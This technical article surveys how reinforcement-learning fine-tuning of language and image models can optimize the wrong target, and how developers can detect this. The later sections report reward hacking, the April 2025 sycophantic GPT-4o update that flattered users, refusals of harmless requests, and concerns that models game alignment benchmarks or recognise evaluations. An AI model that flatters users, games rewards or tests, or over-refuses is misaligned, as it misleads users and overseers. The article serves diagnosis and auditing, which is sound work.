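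∇J = E[Σ_t (r(y) − V(x_{t+1})) · ∇log π(x_t|x_{t+1})],

where V is the expected reward from a given state and serves as a baseline. The formula is exact and needs no sum over orders, because the average over sampled paths takes care of them. But computing it requires a separate pass for every step, and a response typically takes between 100 and 1,000 steps.

The practical algorithm therefore approximates the formula in three ways:

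- It uses only a few steps, usually those where the network's predictions have the highest entropy. Kunde and colleagues prove that the resulting error is at most proportional to the total entropy of the omitted steps.
- It treats the choice of positions as fixed, although the network's confidence determines that choice.
- It estimates V by filling all remaining positions at once with their likeliest tokens and scoring the result. A poor estimate adds noise but does not bias the full gradient, since V is only a baseline.

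Using more steps per response brings each update closer to the exact gradient but leaves time for fewer updates. With 384 GPU-hours of training and responses of 256 tokens, accuracy on school mathematics was 83.4% when training on 4 steps per response, 86.0% on 8 and 83.4% on 16.

The full method reached 94.3% on Sudoku with LLaDA, compared with ESPO's published best of 92.7%. However, Kunde and colleagues measured 72.9% for ESPO's released model when they tested it without a worked example, which they say the original evaluation included.

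### Image diffusion models

Image diffusion models start from random noise and remove some of it at each step, so the probability of a finished image also cannot be computed. Diffusion-DPO (Wallace et al., 2024) adapts preference training to these models. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* that Diffusion-DPO replaces the KL divergence between final images with an upper bound, the divergence between whole denoising paths. It then splits the loss into single steps. Training picks a random noise level, adds noise to both images of a pair, and compares how well the trained and reference models predict that noise.

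Replacing the divergence does not by itself move the optimum. Because the reward depends only on the final image, the best distribution over paths is the reference distribution multiplied by exp(r/β), up to a constant, and its final images follow π* exactly. This result assumes a model that can represent any distribution over paths. Li and colleagues show that, in a version with many samples per prompt, Diffusion-DPO minimizes a forward KL divergence to the optimal paths. They argue that this makes a limited model spread its probability too widely. Their alternative minimizes the reverse divergence and scored best on PickScore, an automatic measure of human preference, with every model and test set they tried.

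*Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Choi, Zhu et al., 2026) varied the loss, the likelihood estimate and the sampler separately. The experiments trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, which tests whether an image contains what the prompt describes. With the ELBO as the likelihood estimate and a deterministic sampler, training with each of four losses raised the GenEval score from 0.24 to between 0.94 and 0.96. Choi and colleagues conclude that the likelihood estimate matters more than the loss. Their best method reached 0.95 in 90 GPU-hours, 4.6 times as efficiently as FlowGRPO, which estimates the likelihood from the denoising path.

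Much of that advantage comes from the sampler. Path-based estimates require random sampling, with about 40 steps per image, whereas the ELBO also works with a deterministic sampler that needs 10. With random sampling, the ELBO was only 1.24 times as fast as FlowGRPO. Within the ELBO family, a closer connection to the likelihood did not help either. Choi and colleagues compared three ways of weighting the noise levels, and only the weighting that follows from the KL divergence between denoising paths failed to train stably.

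## Which checks during training reveal that the wrong target is being optimized?

A run that optimizes the wrong target usually produces normal-looking loss and reward curves. The loss is computed from the surrogate, so it can improve when the stated objective doesn't. The GRPO loss, as Thrampoulidis and colleagues showed, need not change at all. The training reward is more informative, but it is only one of the two terms in the stated objective, and it also rises under most wrong objectives. In the earlier example of two responses with rewards of 1 and 0 and β = 0.1, training on the stated objective raises the average reward from 0.5 to 0.99995, while differentiating k3 in the loss raises it to 0.95. Both curves rise and level off, so a developer who doesn't know the optimum can't tell from them which run has the wrong target.

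Developers therefore need evidence from outside the loss. The checks below run roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive.

### A problem small enough to enumerate

Developers can run their real loss code on a problem with so few possible responses that they can compute every average exactly as a short sum. They weight the gradient of each possible sample by its probability, add up the results, and compare the total with the derivative of J, which they get by changing θ slightly and recomputing J. The sums contain no sampling noise, so any difference is a real error. In the example above, if training has already raised the probability of the better response to 90%, the derivative of J is 0.070. Code that puts k1 in the reward gives exactly this value, but k3 in the loss gives 0.050, k1 in the loss gives 0.090, and k3 in the reward gives 0.110.

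A longer version of the check is to train the small policy to convergence and measure its divergence from the optimum of each candidate objective. Tang and Munos used this method to identify the forward-KL optimum as the actual target of the k3 loss.

Shah and colleagues checked gradients on binary sequences, using a model where the next digit is 1 with probability σ(a + b · m) and m is the number of ones so far. They estimated the gradient from 1,000 sequences, repeated this 200 times, and compared the results with the exact gradient. The bias was low with k1 in the reward and highest with k3 in the reward. Such a model also allows exact tests at realistic lengths, because the probabilities depend only on the position and the count. For sequences of 1,000 digits, these have about 500,000 combinations, while there are 2^1000 possible sequences.

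Some biases are negligible in short responses but not in long ones. If every token has an importance ratio of 1.01, the first-order approximation is nearly exact for ten tokens but far too small for 1,000.

Other simplifications in a test problem can also hide errors. Near π_ref, the forward and reverse divergences have almost the same gradient, so the test policy must start some distance away to distinguish them. With one-token responses, token-level and sequence-level penalties are identical. With a single prompt, dividing by the group's standard deviation only rescales the update. If every response has its own adjustable score, likelihood displacement can't occur. A useful test problem has at least two prompts of different difficulty, responses of unequal length, and a policy whose parameters each affect several responses. To reveal a mismatch between the training and inference engines,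 the test must also use the production inference engine.

### Comparing gradients

On a real model, developers can compare the gradient from one batch with a much more accurate estimate. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 if two gradients point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, applied it to PPO and its predecessor TRPO on simulated robots. They approximated the true gradient with ten million state-action pairs and compared it with estimates from about 2,000 pairs, the usual number for one update. The similarity was low, and sometimes zero or negative, although the robots kept improving.

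That comparison mostly measures noise. The ten-million-sample gradient was also computed from the surrogate, so the gradient from a large enough batch would match it even if the surrogate had the wrong target. Ilyas and colleagues therefore also moved the parameters along the update direction and measured the true reward. Early in training, the surrogate and the reward rose together. Later, steps that raised the surrogate often lowered the reward. With far more samples per update, the two matched much better for TRPO but still not for PPO, so noise can't fully explain PPO's mismatch.

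Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, separate bias from noise. Let c be the cosine between an estimator's average and the true gradient, and let the noise scale ν be the estimator's variance divided by the squared length of its average. For a batch of n responses, the expected similarity is about

c / √(1 + ν/n).

A larger batch reduces the noise but cannot raise the similarity above c. The researchers tested the formula in two simulated control tasks, using an unbiased reference gradient from about two million trajectories. The formula's median error was 0.003 in one task and 0.015 in the other.

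For GRPO in the longest version of the harder task, ν was about 4,000. With a batch of 64, the expected similarity is 0.13 for an unbiased estimator and 0.10 for one with c = 0.8. With 65,536 responses, the figures are 0.97 and 0.78. An ordinary batch therefore provides little evidence of whether the average update points in the wrong direction.

Wei and colleagues measured gradients only in the control tasks, and studies of language models have used much smaller samples. *GradAlign* (2026), which selects training problems by the agreement of their gradients, tested how repeatable these agreement scores are on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Two independent sets of scores correlated at 0.30 with 32 responses per problem, 0.49 with 128 and 0.79 with 512.

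Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, measured the squared error of language-model gradients at four checkpoints on each of four datasets. With P prompts and G responses to each, and the average reward of the other responses as the baseline, the expected error is

a/P + b/(P · G) + d/(P · G · (G − 1)),

where a, b and d don't depend on P or G. Every term shrinks towards zero as P grows, so an error that levels off instead would indicate bias.

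Squared error also measures differences in the gradient's length, which the cosine ignores. For example, including a response's own reward in the group mean scales the gradient by (G − 1)/G. Changing the learning rate can compensate for this only if the loss has no other term. If the loss includes a KL penalty, the effect is the same as multiplying β by G/(G − 1), a 14% increase for groups of eight.

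The cosine between the actual update and the ideal gradient can also be high when the objective has changed. *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that on a single prompt, GRPO's expected update is the ideal gradient multiplied by a number, so the two are parallel. Suppose the model solves one prompt 1% of the time and another 50% of the time, and each success rate has its own log-odds parameter. In large groups, GRPO multiplies the harder prompt's gradient by five times as much as the easier prompt's, but the cosine is still 0.99 because the harder prompt contributes little to either the update or the ideal gradient. Comparing each prompt's share of the two would reveal the difference.

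Training can fail even when its updates align closely with the gradient of accuracy. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a reward that credits each segment of a solution with the change in the estimated chance of success. They compared the reward's update with an independent estimate of the accuracy gradient, using only the components that no reweighting of whole answers could produce. When they gave the reward a high weight, the cosine similarity between the two stayed between 0.97 and 1.00 at every checkpoint, while accuracy fell from 25% to 12%. The KL divergence from the starting model was about 30 times that of runs with a low weight. Singh and colleagues consider this consistent with over-optimizing the reward. Their measure leaves out the part of the update that does reweight whole answers, so it could have missed an error there.

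A related test that accounts for noise ranked the variants of this reward correctly but overestimated the resulting accuracy by one to two points, as much as the gains Singh and colleagues were trying to detect. Computing a more accurate reference gradient from two million answers of 300 tokens each would take 600 million tokens, about 50 times the token budget for one of their full training runs.

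### Logging what the loss leaves out

The most direct check is to log J itself. Nobody can compute it exactly, but the average of r − β · log(π/π_ref) over fresh responses is an unbiased estimate, and logging it requires no differentiation. In the earlier example, GRPO trains in groups of two on responses with rewards of 0.51 and 0.50, with β = 0.1. The average reward rises from 0.505 to 0.510, but J falls from 0.505 to 0.459, because the policy moves so far from π_ref that the penalty outweighs the gain in reward.

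J can rise even when the target is wrong. With rewards of 1 and 0 and k3 in the loss, J rises from 0.50 to 0.90, and only a comparison with the optimum of 0.93 reveals the shortfall. For a real model, the optimum is unknown, but developers can compare two runs. The run with the higher J is closer to π*, because J falls short of its optimum by β · KL(π‖π*). Estimating J takes many samples. If β = 0.05 and log-ratios have a standard deviation of 10, the penalty term alone has a standard error of 0.005 with 10,000 responses. J is also computed from the training reward, so it can't reveal a flaw in that reward.

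Singh and colleagues found a flaw in their answer checker, which accepted the last number in a response if the model had not put its answer in a box. During training, models gradually stopped boxing their answers. A stricter checker removed this drift without lowering accuracy. The share of boxed answers is easy to log, but the error it reveals is in the stated objective, so optimizing that objective exactly would not have removed it.

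The KL divergence from the starting model is useful to monitor even when training doesn't penalize it. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert says practitioners watch it because a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model. He shows a healthy run with the penalty coefficient β set to 0, in which the reward climbs while the divergence rises and then wanders. Early systems for training on human feedback instead adjusted β by up to 2% per step to hold the divergence near a target. This adjustment can hide an error in the penalty's strength. If the penalty's gradient were ten times too strong, β would fall until the divergence reached its target anyway, so developers would have to watch β to notice the error.

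A flat KL curve can be misleading too. In *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, the training reward of a GRPO run fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 in 650 steps, yet the k1 and k3 KL estimates of the policy's movement stayed close to those of the mismatch-free run. The training engine computed both probabilities in these estimates, so they did not account for the policy that had generated the responses.

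The researchers found a clearer signal in −(ρ − 1) · A, each token's contribution to the change in the loss, where ρ is the token's importance ratio and A is its advantage. With mismatched engines, this quantity shifted more for worse-than-average responses than for better ones. The average gap between the engines' log-probabilities was small, but the largest gaps were close to 1, so developers need to log the maximum as well as the mean.

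*GAC* (2026) proposes using the cosine between consecutive gradients to detect stale samples. The cosine stayed near zero when the current policy generated the responses, but became large and unstable when an older one did. A value near zero doesn't prove that the target is right, because noise alone makes consecutive gradients nearly perpendicular. With ν = 4,000 and 64 responses per batch, the expected cosine is about 0.016 even if the true gradient stays the same.

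Developers can also track calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) reports that GRPO makes models overconfident about random outcomes. It also tests GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, which helps isolate the effect of that division.

### Changing one approximation and retraining

Retraining with only the approximation changed shows whether it affects the finished model. It doesn't necessarily show which version has the right target, since a biased method can perform better because it is less noisy. When Wei and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, the best version of PPO beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points with batches of 4 and 16 responses. With batches of 1,024 and 4,096, GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO. An experiment at only one batch size could have favored either method.

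The result also depends on what the researchers hold equal. In the matched-compute experiments by Singh and colleagues, the segment-level reward scored 1.5 points higher than ordinary GRPO after the same number of updates, but 7.8 points lower after the same training time and 14.3 points lower after the same number of generated tokens. It fell behind on those two measures because estimating the chances of success used 91% of all tokens.

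Measuring small differences requires many runs and a well-tuned baseline. Singh and colleagues used at least 54 random seeds per model to measure gains of 0.8 and 1.7 points from a method that selects prompts of medium difficulty. Ordinary GRPO with twice the initial learning rate came within half a point of that method. A change that only makes updates larger can therefore look like a better objective.

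Approximations also interact. Putting k1 in the reward worked best for Shah and colleagues, but GRPO collapsed when Yao and colleagues combined that placement with division by the group's standard deviation. Testing each change separately would not have predicted the collapse. Researchers can find out which of two runs came closer to the stated objective by comparing J on fresh responses from both final models, whatever their benchmark scores.

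### A signal for each approximation

| Approximation | Signal that would expose it | What the signal misses |
|---|---|---|
| One score per response | Log-odds from repeated comparisons of three responses do not sum to zero around the triangle | Disagreement between groups of people over a single pair |
| Fixed preference pairs instead of fresh samples | J falls on fresh responses, scored by a separate reward model, while the DPO loss improves | Errors in that reward model, and responses the policy almost never writes |
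| A loss that depends only on a difference in log-probabilities | The log-probability of preferred responses falls | Whether the lost probability went to good rewordings or to bad answers |
| A sum of token deviations instead of a product of ratios | The two differ on full-length responses | Contexts that no sampled response contains |
| Responses from an older policy | The cosine between consecutive gradients becomes large and unstable | A bias smaller than the noise |
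| Training-engine probabilities for text from another engine | The engines' log-probabilities for sampled tokens differ, especially at the maximum | Differences on tokens that the inference engine rarely samples |
| Division by the group's standard deviation | J falls while the reward rises, or very hard prompts improve at the expense of moderately hard ones | Cases where all prompts improve together |
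| Division by response length | Wrong answers lengthen while correct ones do not | Whether harder problems simply need longer answers |
| Differentiating a KL estimate | The average update on an enumerable problem differs from the derivative of J | The error itself, if the test policy is close to π_ref |
| Matching a reference or teacher one token at a time | The same test fails once responses have several tokens | Whether the exact gradient would produce a better model |
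| A lower bound instead of an answer's log-probability | The bound differs from the exact value on texts short enough to sum over all orders of filling | A gap that appears only in longer texts |

### Library defaults

Developers who use a library's default settings may not be optimizing the formula in the paper that introduced their algorithm. For example, Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* says that the GRPO trainer in TRL, an open training library, by default leaves out the original GRPO loss's KL penalty (by setting β to 0) and its division by response length. According to Mintlify's *grpo trainer*, a third-party copy of the documentation, the default loss averages over all active tokens in the batch, and the trainer still divides by the group's standard deviation. The trainer also loads no reference model when β is 0. A default run therefore can't have a faulty KL penalty, but it also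 lacks the reference model needed to plot the KL divergence.

In verl, another open library, the KL loss is off by default. verl's *Config Explanation* lists k3 as the default estimator for this loss and 0.001 as the default coefficient. verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, a guide from an older release, tells users to turn the loss on for GRPO. Anyone who turns it on with the default estimator gets the gradient of a forward KL divergence at each token.

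The guide lists other estimators, including k1 and k2, and the choice of estimator changes the target. When responses are sampled from the current policy, the "abs" option, which uses the absolute value of the log-ratio, gives the gradient of twice the total variation distance.

*训练配置参数与指标说明*, verl's table of parameters, lists averaging the loss over all tokens as the default and shows that verl calculates entropy only if the user requests it. Averaging over all tokens gives every token in a batch equal weight, but a token counts for less in a batch of long responses because the loss is divided by the batch's total length. The "seq-mean-token-mean" option instead averages within each response first, as the original GRPO does.

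Other libraries handle the penalty differently:

- OpenRLHF: according to Shah and colleagues, users who want k1 in the reward should select k1 and leave the KL-loss option unset.
- Open Instruct: according to Lambert, it applies a fixed β of 0.05 directly in the loss.
- TorchRL: PyTorch's documentation states that the GRPO loss uses k3 for its KL penalty.
- Prime-RL: Shah and colleagues report that it appears to have removed its KL loss entirely.

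### What papers and model reports disclose

The name of an algorithm therefore doesn't identify the objective. Two teams could both report training with GRPO, even if one used no KL penalty and the other used a forward KL penalty. A published formula may not identify the objective either, because the code can differ from it. Open-source PPO code, for example, includes an undocumented division by length. For GSPO, Hugging Face's instructions for reproducing the paper set β to 0 and cite a GitHub comment as the source.

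Lambert lists GLM-5 and the Kimi models from K2 to K3 among recent models trained without a KL penalty. For TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal, he and his colleagues found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set its coefficient β to 0. Without a penalty, how far the model moves from its starting point depends on the number and size of the updates, so readers need those details instead of β.

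To work out what a run optimized, a reader needs to know which KL estimator it used and where the estimator enters, how the software normalizes advantages and averages the loss, and how many updates it makes per batch. The reader also needs to know which engines the run used and their number formats. The DeepSeek-V3.2 technical report gives one of these details, the formula for its corrected KL estimate. A complete configuration file would give most of them if it included the library's version number, because defaults and options change between releases.

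## Can a drifted target be recognized from the finished model's behaviour?

Users and outside auditors rarely see more than the finished model's answers, and the same bad trait in those answers can have several causes. If a model's answers are too long, its reward model may have learned from annotators who liked long answers, in which case a policy that maximized the stated objective exactly would be long-winded too. The loss may have been divided by response length, which weakens the penalty on long wrong answers. Or the model may have trained on hard problems that need long answers and learned to answer easy questions at length too. Likewise, a model that refuses harmless requests may have been trained with a reward that penalized harmful answers too heavily, or it may come from sequence-level distillation with a teacher that seldom refuses them.

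Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Several mechanisms can produce this effect, and Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) also caution in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, that symptoms alone don't identify which one is at work.

Let g(π) be the average quality of a policy's answers according to some measure that played no part in training. The change that training brings about then has two parts:

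g(π) − g(π_ref) = [g(π*) − g(π_ref)] + [g(π) − g(π*)].

The first bracket is the effect of the stated objective, namely the reward and β. The second covers everything between the formula and the model: the surrogate, sampling noise, unfinished training, the network's limits, and poor generalization to new prompts. Testing the model before and after training measures only the sum of the two.

### Overoptimization curves

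The best-known symptom is a reward that keeps rising while an independent measure of quality starts to fall. Gao and colleagues showed this in 2022, using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and then declined. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues found a similar inverted U for DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model.

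The square root follows from the stated objective. When β is large, the optimal policy improves quality by about cov(r, quality)/β, where the covariance is taken over responses from π_ref. The policy's divergence from π_ref is about var(r)/(2β²). The gain is therefore proportional to the square root of the divergence, provided that better answers score higher on average. It turns into a loss if the very highest scores go to bad answers. Calculations in *Chasing the Tail* (2025) support this. When the reward was wrong among the top-scoring responses, the win rate looked acceptable at a small divergence and collapsed at a large one. When the reward ranked only the best 10% correctly, the win rate came close to the ideal curve at a moderate divergence.

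Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured such curves for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. They trained it on one reward model, the proxy, and evaluated it with a larger one, the gold model, which agreed with the proxy on 85.7% of pairs. They logged the KL divergence but did not penalize it. The table gives gains over the starting model at the point where the gold reward peaked, averaged over five runs. Their method, DRRO, adds a bonus for responses that score well but have a low probability.

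| Method | Gold reward | Proxy reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 39 |
| DRRO | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32 |

PPO and GRPO optimized the same proxy, but their gold rewards peaked at quite different divergences, so the position of the peak depends on the optimizer as well as the reward. The gold reward is also a model's estimate of human preference, so a decline in it doesn't necessarily mean that people would like the outputs less.

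Other studies trace part of the problem to the surrogate. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) compares the gradients of a direct method's loss and the KL penalty. The two gradients stayed closely aligned at every β when importance weights were used, and the paper concludes that the weights keep the penalty effective even when the policy is far from π_ref. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) describes clipping importance ratios as a way to reduce the risk of overoptimization in image generators.

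A flawed reward doesn't always cause a downturn in quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which quality can also improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. For instance, a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant does no harm. Developers also can't rule out problems with a reward model by measuring its accuracy on test pairs. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that judge models that reason before scoring did better on validation tasks, but their advantage shrank and often reversed when a policy trained against them.

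### One behaviour, two causes

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example small enough to separate the causes exactly. The reference policy produces response A 49% of the time, B 49% and C 2%. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the reward also credits an irrelevant feature that C has a lot of, so the rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The table extends the example to several values of β and adds GRPO's stationary policy, calculated with Vojnovic and Yun's formula for very large groups.

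| Policy | Share of C | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| Exact optimum, β = 0.1 | 3.8% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| Exact optimum, β = 0.04 | 6.1% | 0.617 | 0.861 |
| Exact optimum, β = 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| Exact optimum, β = 0.001 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 98% | 0.639 | 0.411 |

Across the exact optima, reward rises throughout while quality peaks and then falls, so they show a complete overoptimization curve without any surrogate. The last two policies are nearly identical, but a developer would have to fix them differently. With β = 0.001, the optimal policy under the stated objective produces C. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy produces C only 3.8% of the time, and GRPO produces it so often mainly because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies a reward difference of 0.02.

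In the GRPO case, neither the reward nor the surrogate is sufficient on its own to produce the trait. The surrogate turned a small flaw in the reward into the model's usual answer, but GRPO would have avoided C if the reward had ranked it last. Asking how much of the trait would remain under exact optimization is therefore more useful than asking which of the two was to blame.

### The resampling test

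That quantity can be estimated without training anything. The formula for π* multiplies the reference policy's probabilities by exp(r/β), so a sample of reference responses with those weights approximates a sample from π*:

1. Draw N responses to a prompt from π_ref and score each with the reward used in training.
2. Give each response the weight exp(r/β) and divide by the sum of the weights.
3. Add up the weights of the responses that show the trait.
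4. Compare the result with the trait's frequency in π_ref and in the trained model.

In the example, 1,000 reference responses would include about 20 copies of C. With β = 0.1, their weights would add up to about 3.8%, far below GRPO's 98%. With β = 0.001, they would add up to nearly 100%, which matches the trained model and suggests that the cause is the reward or the small β.

| Where the trait is common | Likely source |
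|---|---|
| Already in π_ref | An earlier stage of training |
| In the reweighted sample and the trained model | The reward, or too small a β |
| Only in the trained model | The surrogate, the optimizer or the limits of the network |
| Only in the reweighted sample | Training that stopped early, or a surrogate that suppresses the trait |

To detect poor generalization, developers can run the test separately on training prompts and new ones. If the trained model matches the reweighted sample only on the training prompts, it has probably carried a habit over from them to the new ones. This requires a reward that can score responses to the new prompts, which a checker for mathematics answers usually can't do.

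Researchers have used weights of this kind mainly inside training rather than for diagnosis. Wang and colleagues use them to estimate DRRO's bonus from a handful of samples, with a target distribution related to π* but not identical to it. Their error bound applies to any bounded weights, including exp(r/β). For a trait that is either present or absent, the estimate from K samples is, with a probability of at least 1 − η, within

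4 · (U/ν) · √(log(4/η)/(2K))

of the true frequency, once K is at least 2 · (U/ν)² · log(4/η). U is the largest possible weight and ν the average one. Large reward differences or a small β raise U/ν, and with it the number of samples needed.

If rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the test fails quickly as s grows relative to β. A weighted sample of N responses then carries as much information as N · exp(−s²/β²) equally weighted ones. For 10,000 responses, that is about 3,700 if s equals β, 183 if s is twice β, and one if s is three times β. If s is 1 and β is 0.1, s is ten times β, and a single response would nearly always dominate the result.

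Rare traits cause a more misleading failure. The earlier response, which π_ref produces once in a million times, has a reward of 1 while all others get 0. With β = 0.1, its true frequency under π* is 2.2%. A sample of 10,000 responses from π_ref misses it 99% of the time, and the test then wrongly attributes the model's behaviour to the surrogate. If the sample contains it once, the estimated frequency under π* is 69%.

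Such failures are likely for heavily trained models because typical responses from a policy with a divergence of D from π_ref are roughly exp(D) times rarer under π_ref. That factor is about 700 billion at PPO's peak in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. Developers can avoid this problem by repeating the training run with a larger β, which keeps π* closer to π_ref, but some surrogate errors, such as using the wrong direction of KL, nearly vanish when the policy stays that close.

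A different use of the same formula avoids sampling from π_ref. If the trained policy equals π*, then

r(y) − β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

has the same value, β · log Z, for every response to a prompt. In the example, it should be 0.57 for all three responses. At GRPO's resting point it is 0.93 for A, 1.00 for B and 0.25 for C, and the low value means that the model produces C too often. Developers can compute this from the model's own answers, however far it has moved. The log-ratios of long answers vary a great deal for reasons unrelated to the trait, so they would need to compare averages over many answers with and without it. The check can't reveal good answers that the model has stopped producing.

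### Recovering the reward from behaviour

Both tests require the reward and the reference policy. Inverse reinforcement learning could remove the need for the reward by inferring one from behaviour. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) applied it to models trained to avoid toxic language and reported that the recovered rewards captured the training objective, but that the data did not determine them uniquely.

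In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) address this ambiguity by inferring a distribution over possible rewards. They trained a model with PPO to produce less toxic continuations, using a toxicity classifier as the known reward. They then paired each of its continuations with one from the original model, treated the trained model's continuation as preferred, and fitted a Bradley–Terry model whose score is a weighted sum of text features. A wide distribution over the weights means many rewards fit the behaviour. New rounds of pairs should narrow it. If irrelevant keywords make the inferred reward more certain instead of less, it has probably learned a shortcut. When they trained the original model on the inferred reward, toxicity fell about as much as it had with the known reward.

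More data can't remove all of the ambiguity, because adding a constant to every reward for a prompt, or multiplying the rewards and β by the same number, leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Behaviour also doesn't reveal the rewards of responses that neither model produces, or separate the effects of two features that always occur together. *Learning from Failures* (2025) notes that infinitely many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Its method focuses on the pairs that a recovered reward gets wrong, which narrows the set of candidates but can't distinguish between rewards with the same optimal policy.

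Inverse reinforcement learning also has difficulty with a drifted target, because it finds a reward for which the observed policy would be optimal and so attributes every error of the surrogate to the reward. When the preferred responses come from the trained model and the rejected ones from π_ref, the best-fitting unrestricted score is log(π/π_ref), whatever loss produced π. This equals r/β, up to a constant for each prompt, only if training reached π*. For the GRPO policy in the example, the recovered reward puts C ahead of A by 0.70, while the real lead is 0.02. An auditor would conclude that the reward model strongly favoured C.

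Retraining on the inferred reward doesn't resolve this, because Bou and colleagues used PPO for both runs, and a flaw in PPO's surrogate would affect both. The recovered reward can still show what a model has come to favour. *IR$^3$* (2026) trains a separate network to represent the recovered reward, then searches inside that network for features linked to reward hacking. To find out whether those features came from the original reward, an auditor would have to compare it with the recovered one.

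### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after the rollout finished. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum copy of the company's first explanation, attributed the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI later gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

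The update's offline evaluations generally looked good, and in A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the favourable numbers, released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

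OpenAI believes that several changes in the update together weakened the primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. One of these changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. The A/B tests also relied partly on such ratings, so they were not an independent measure of quality, and a model that had learned to win approval would do well on them.

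A modest change of this kind can reverse a model's behaviour. Suppose, for example, that π_ref gives a candid and a flattering answer equally often, the primary reward favours candour by 0.2, and user ratings favour flattery by 0.3. With β = 0.1, the primary reward alone leads to flattery 12% of the time, and an equal average of the two signals leads to flattery 62% of the time. Both figures can be calculated before any training by reweighting one set of reference responses under each reward. OpenAI calls its assessment early and reports no comparison of this kind, so we cannot tell from its account how much the optimizer contributed.

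### Assessments of current models

Developers now test for many more traits. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed evaluations, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing. But good results, like bad ones, can have more than one explanation. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that companies report.

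Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers whether the company's models might have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behaviour in general. Anthropic judges this unlikely based on tests of the models, but only "somewhat unlikely" based on evidence about the training processes. The report's stated limitations include that models may recognize evaluations more often than Anthropic believes, and that some misalignment may appear only in circumstances that are hard to find.

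The evaluation group METR reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version and call their review relatively lightweight. They had less access to information than Anthropic has since announced for independent evaluators. Outsiders can't run the resampling test from a written report alone, because it needs the reward and samples from the reference policy. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR kept all its conclusions through the publication process.
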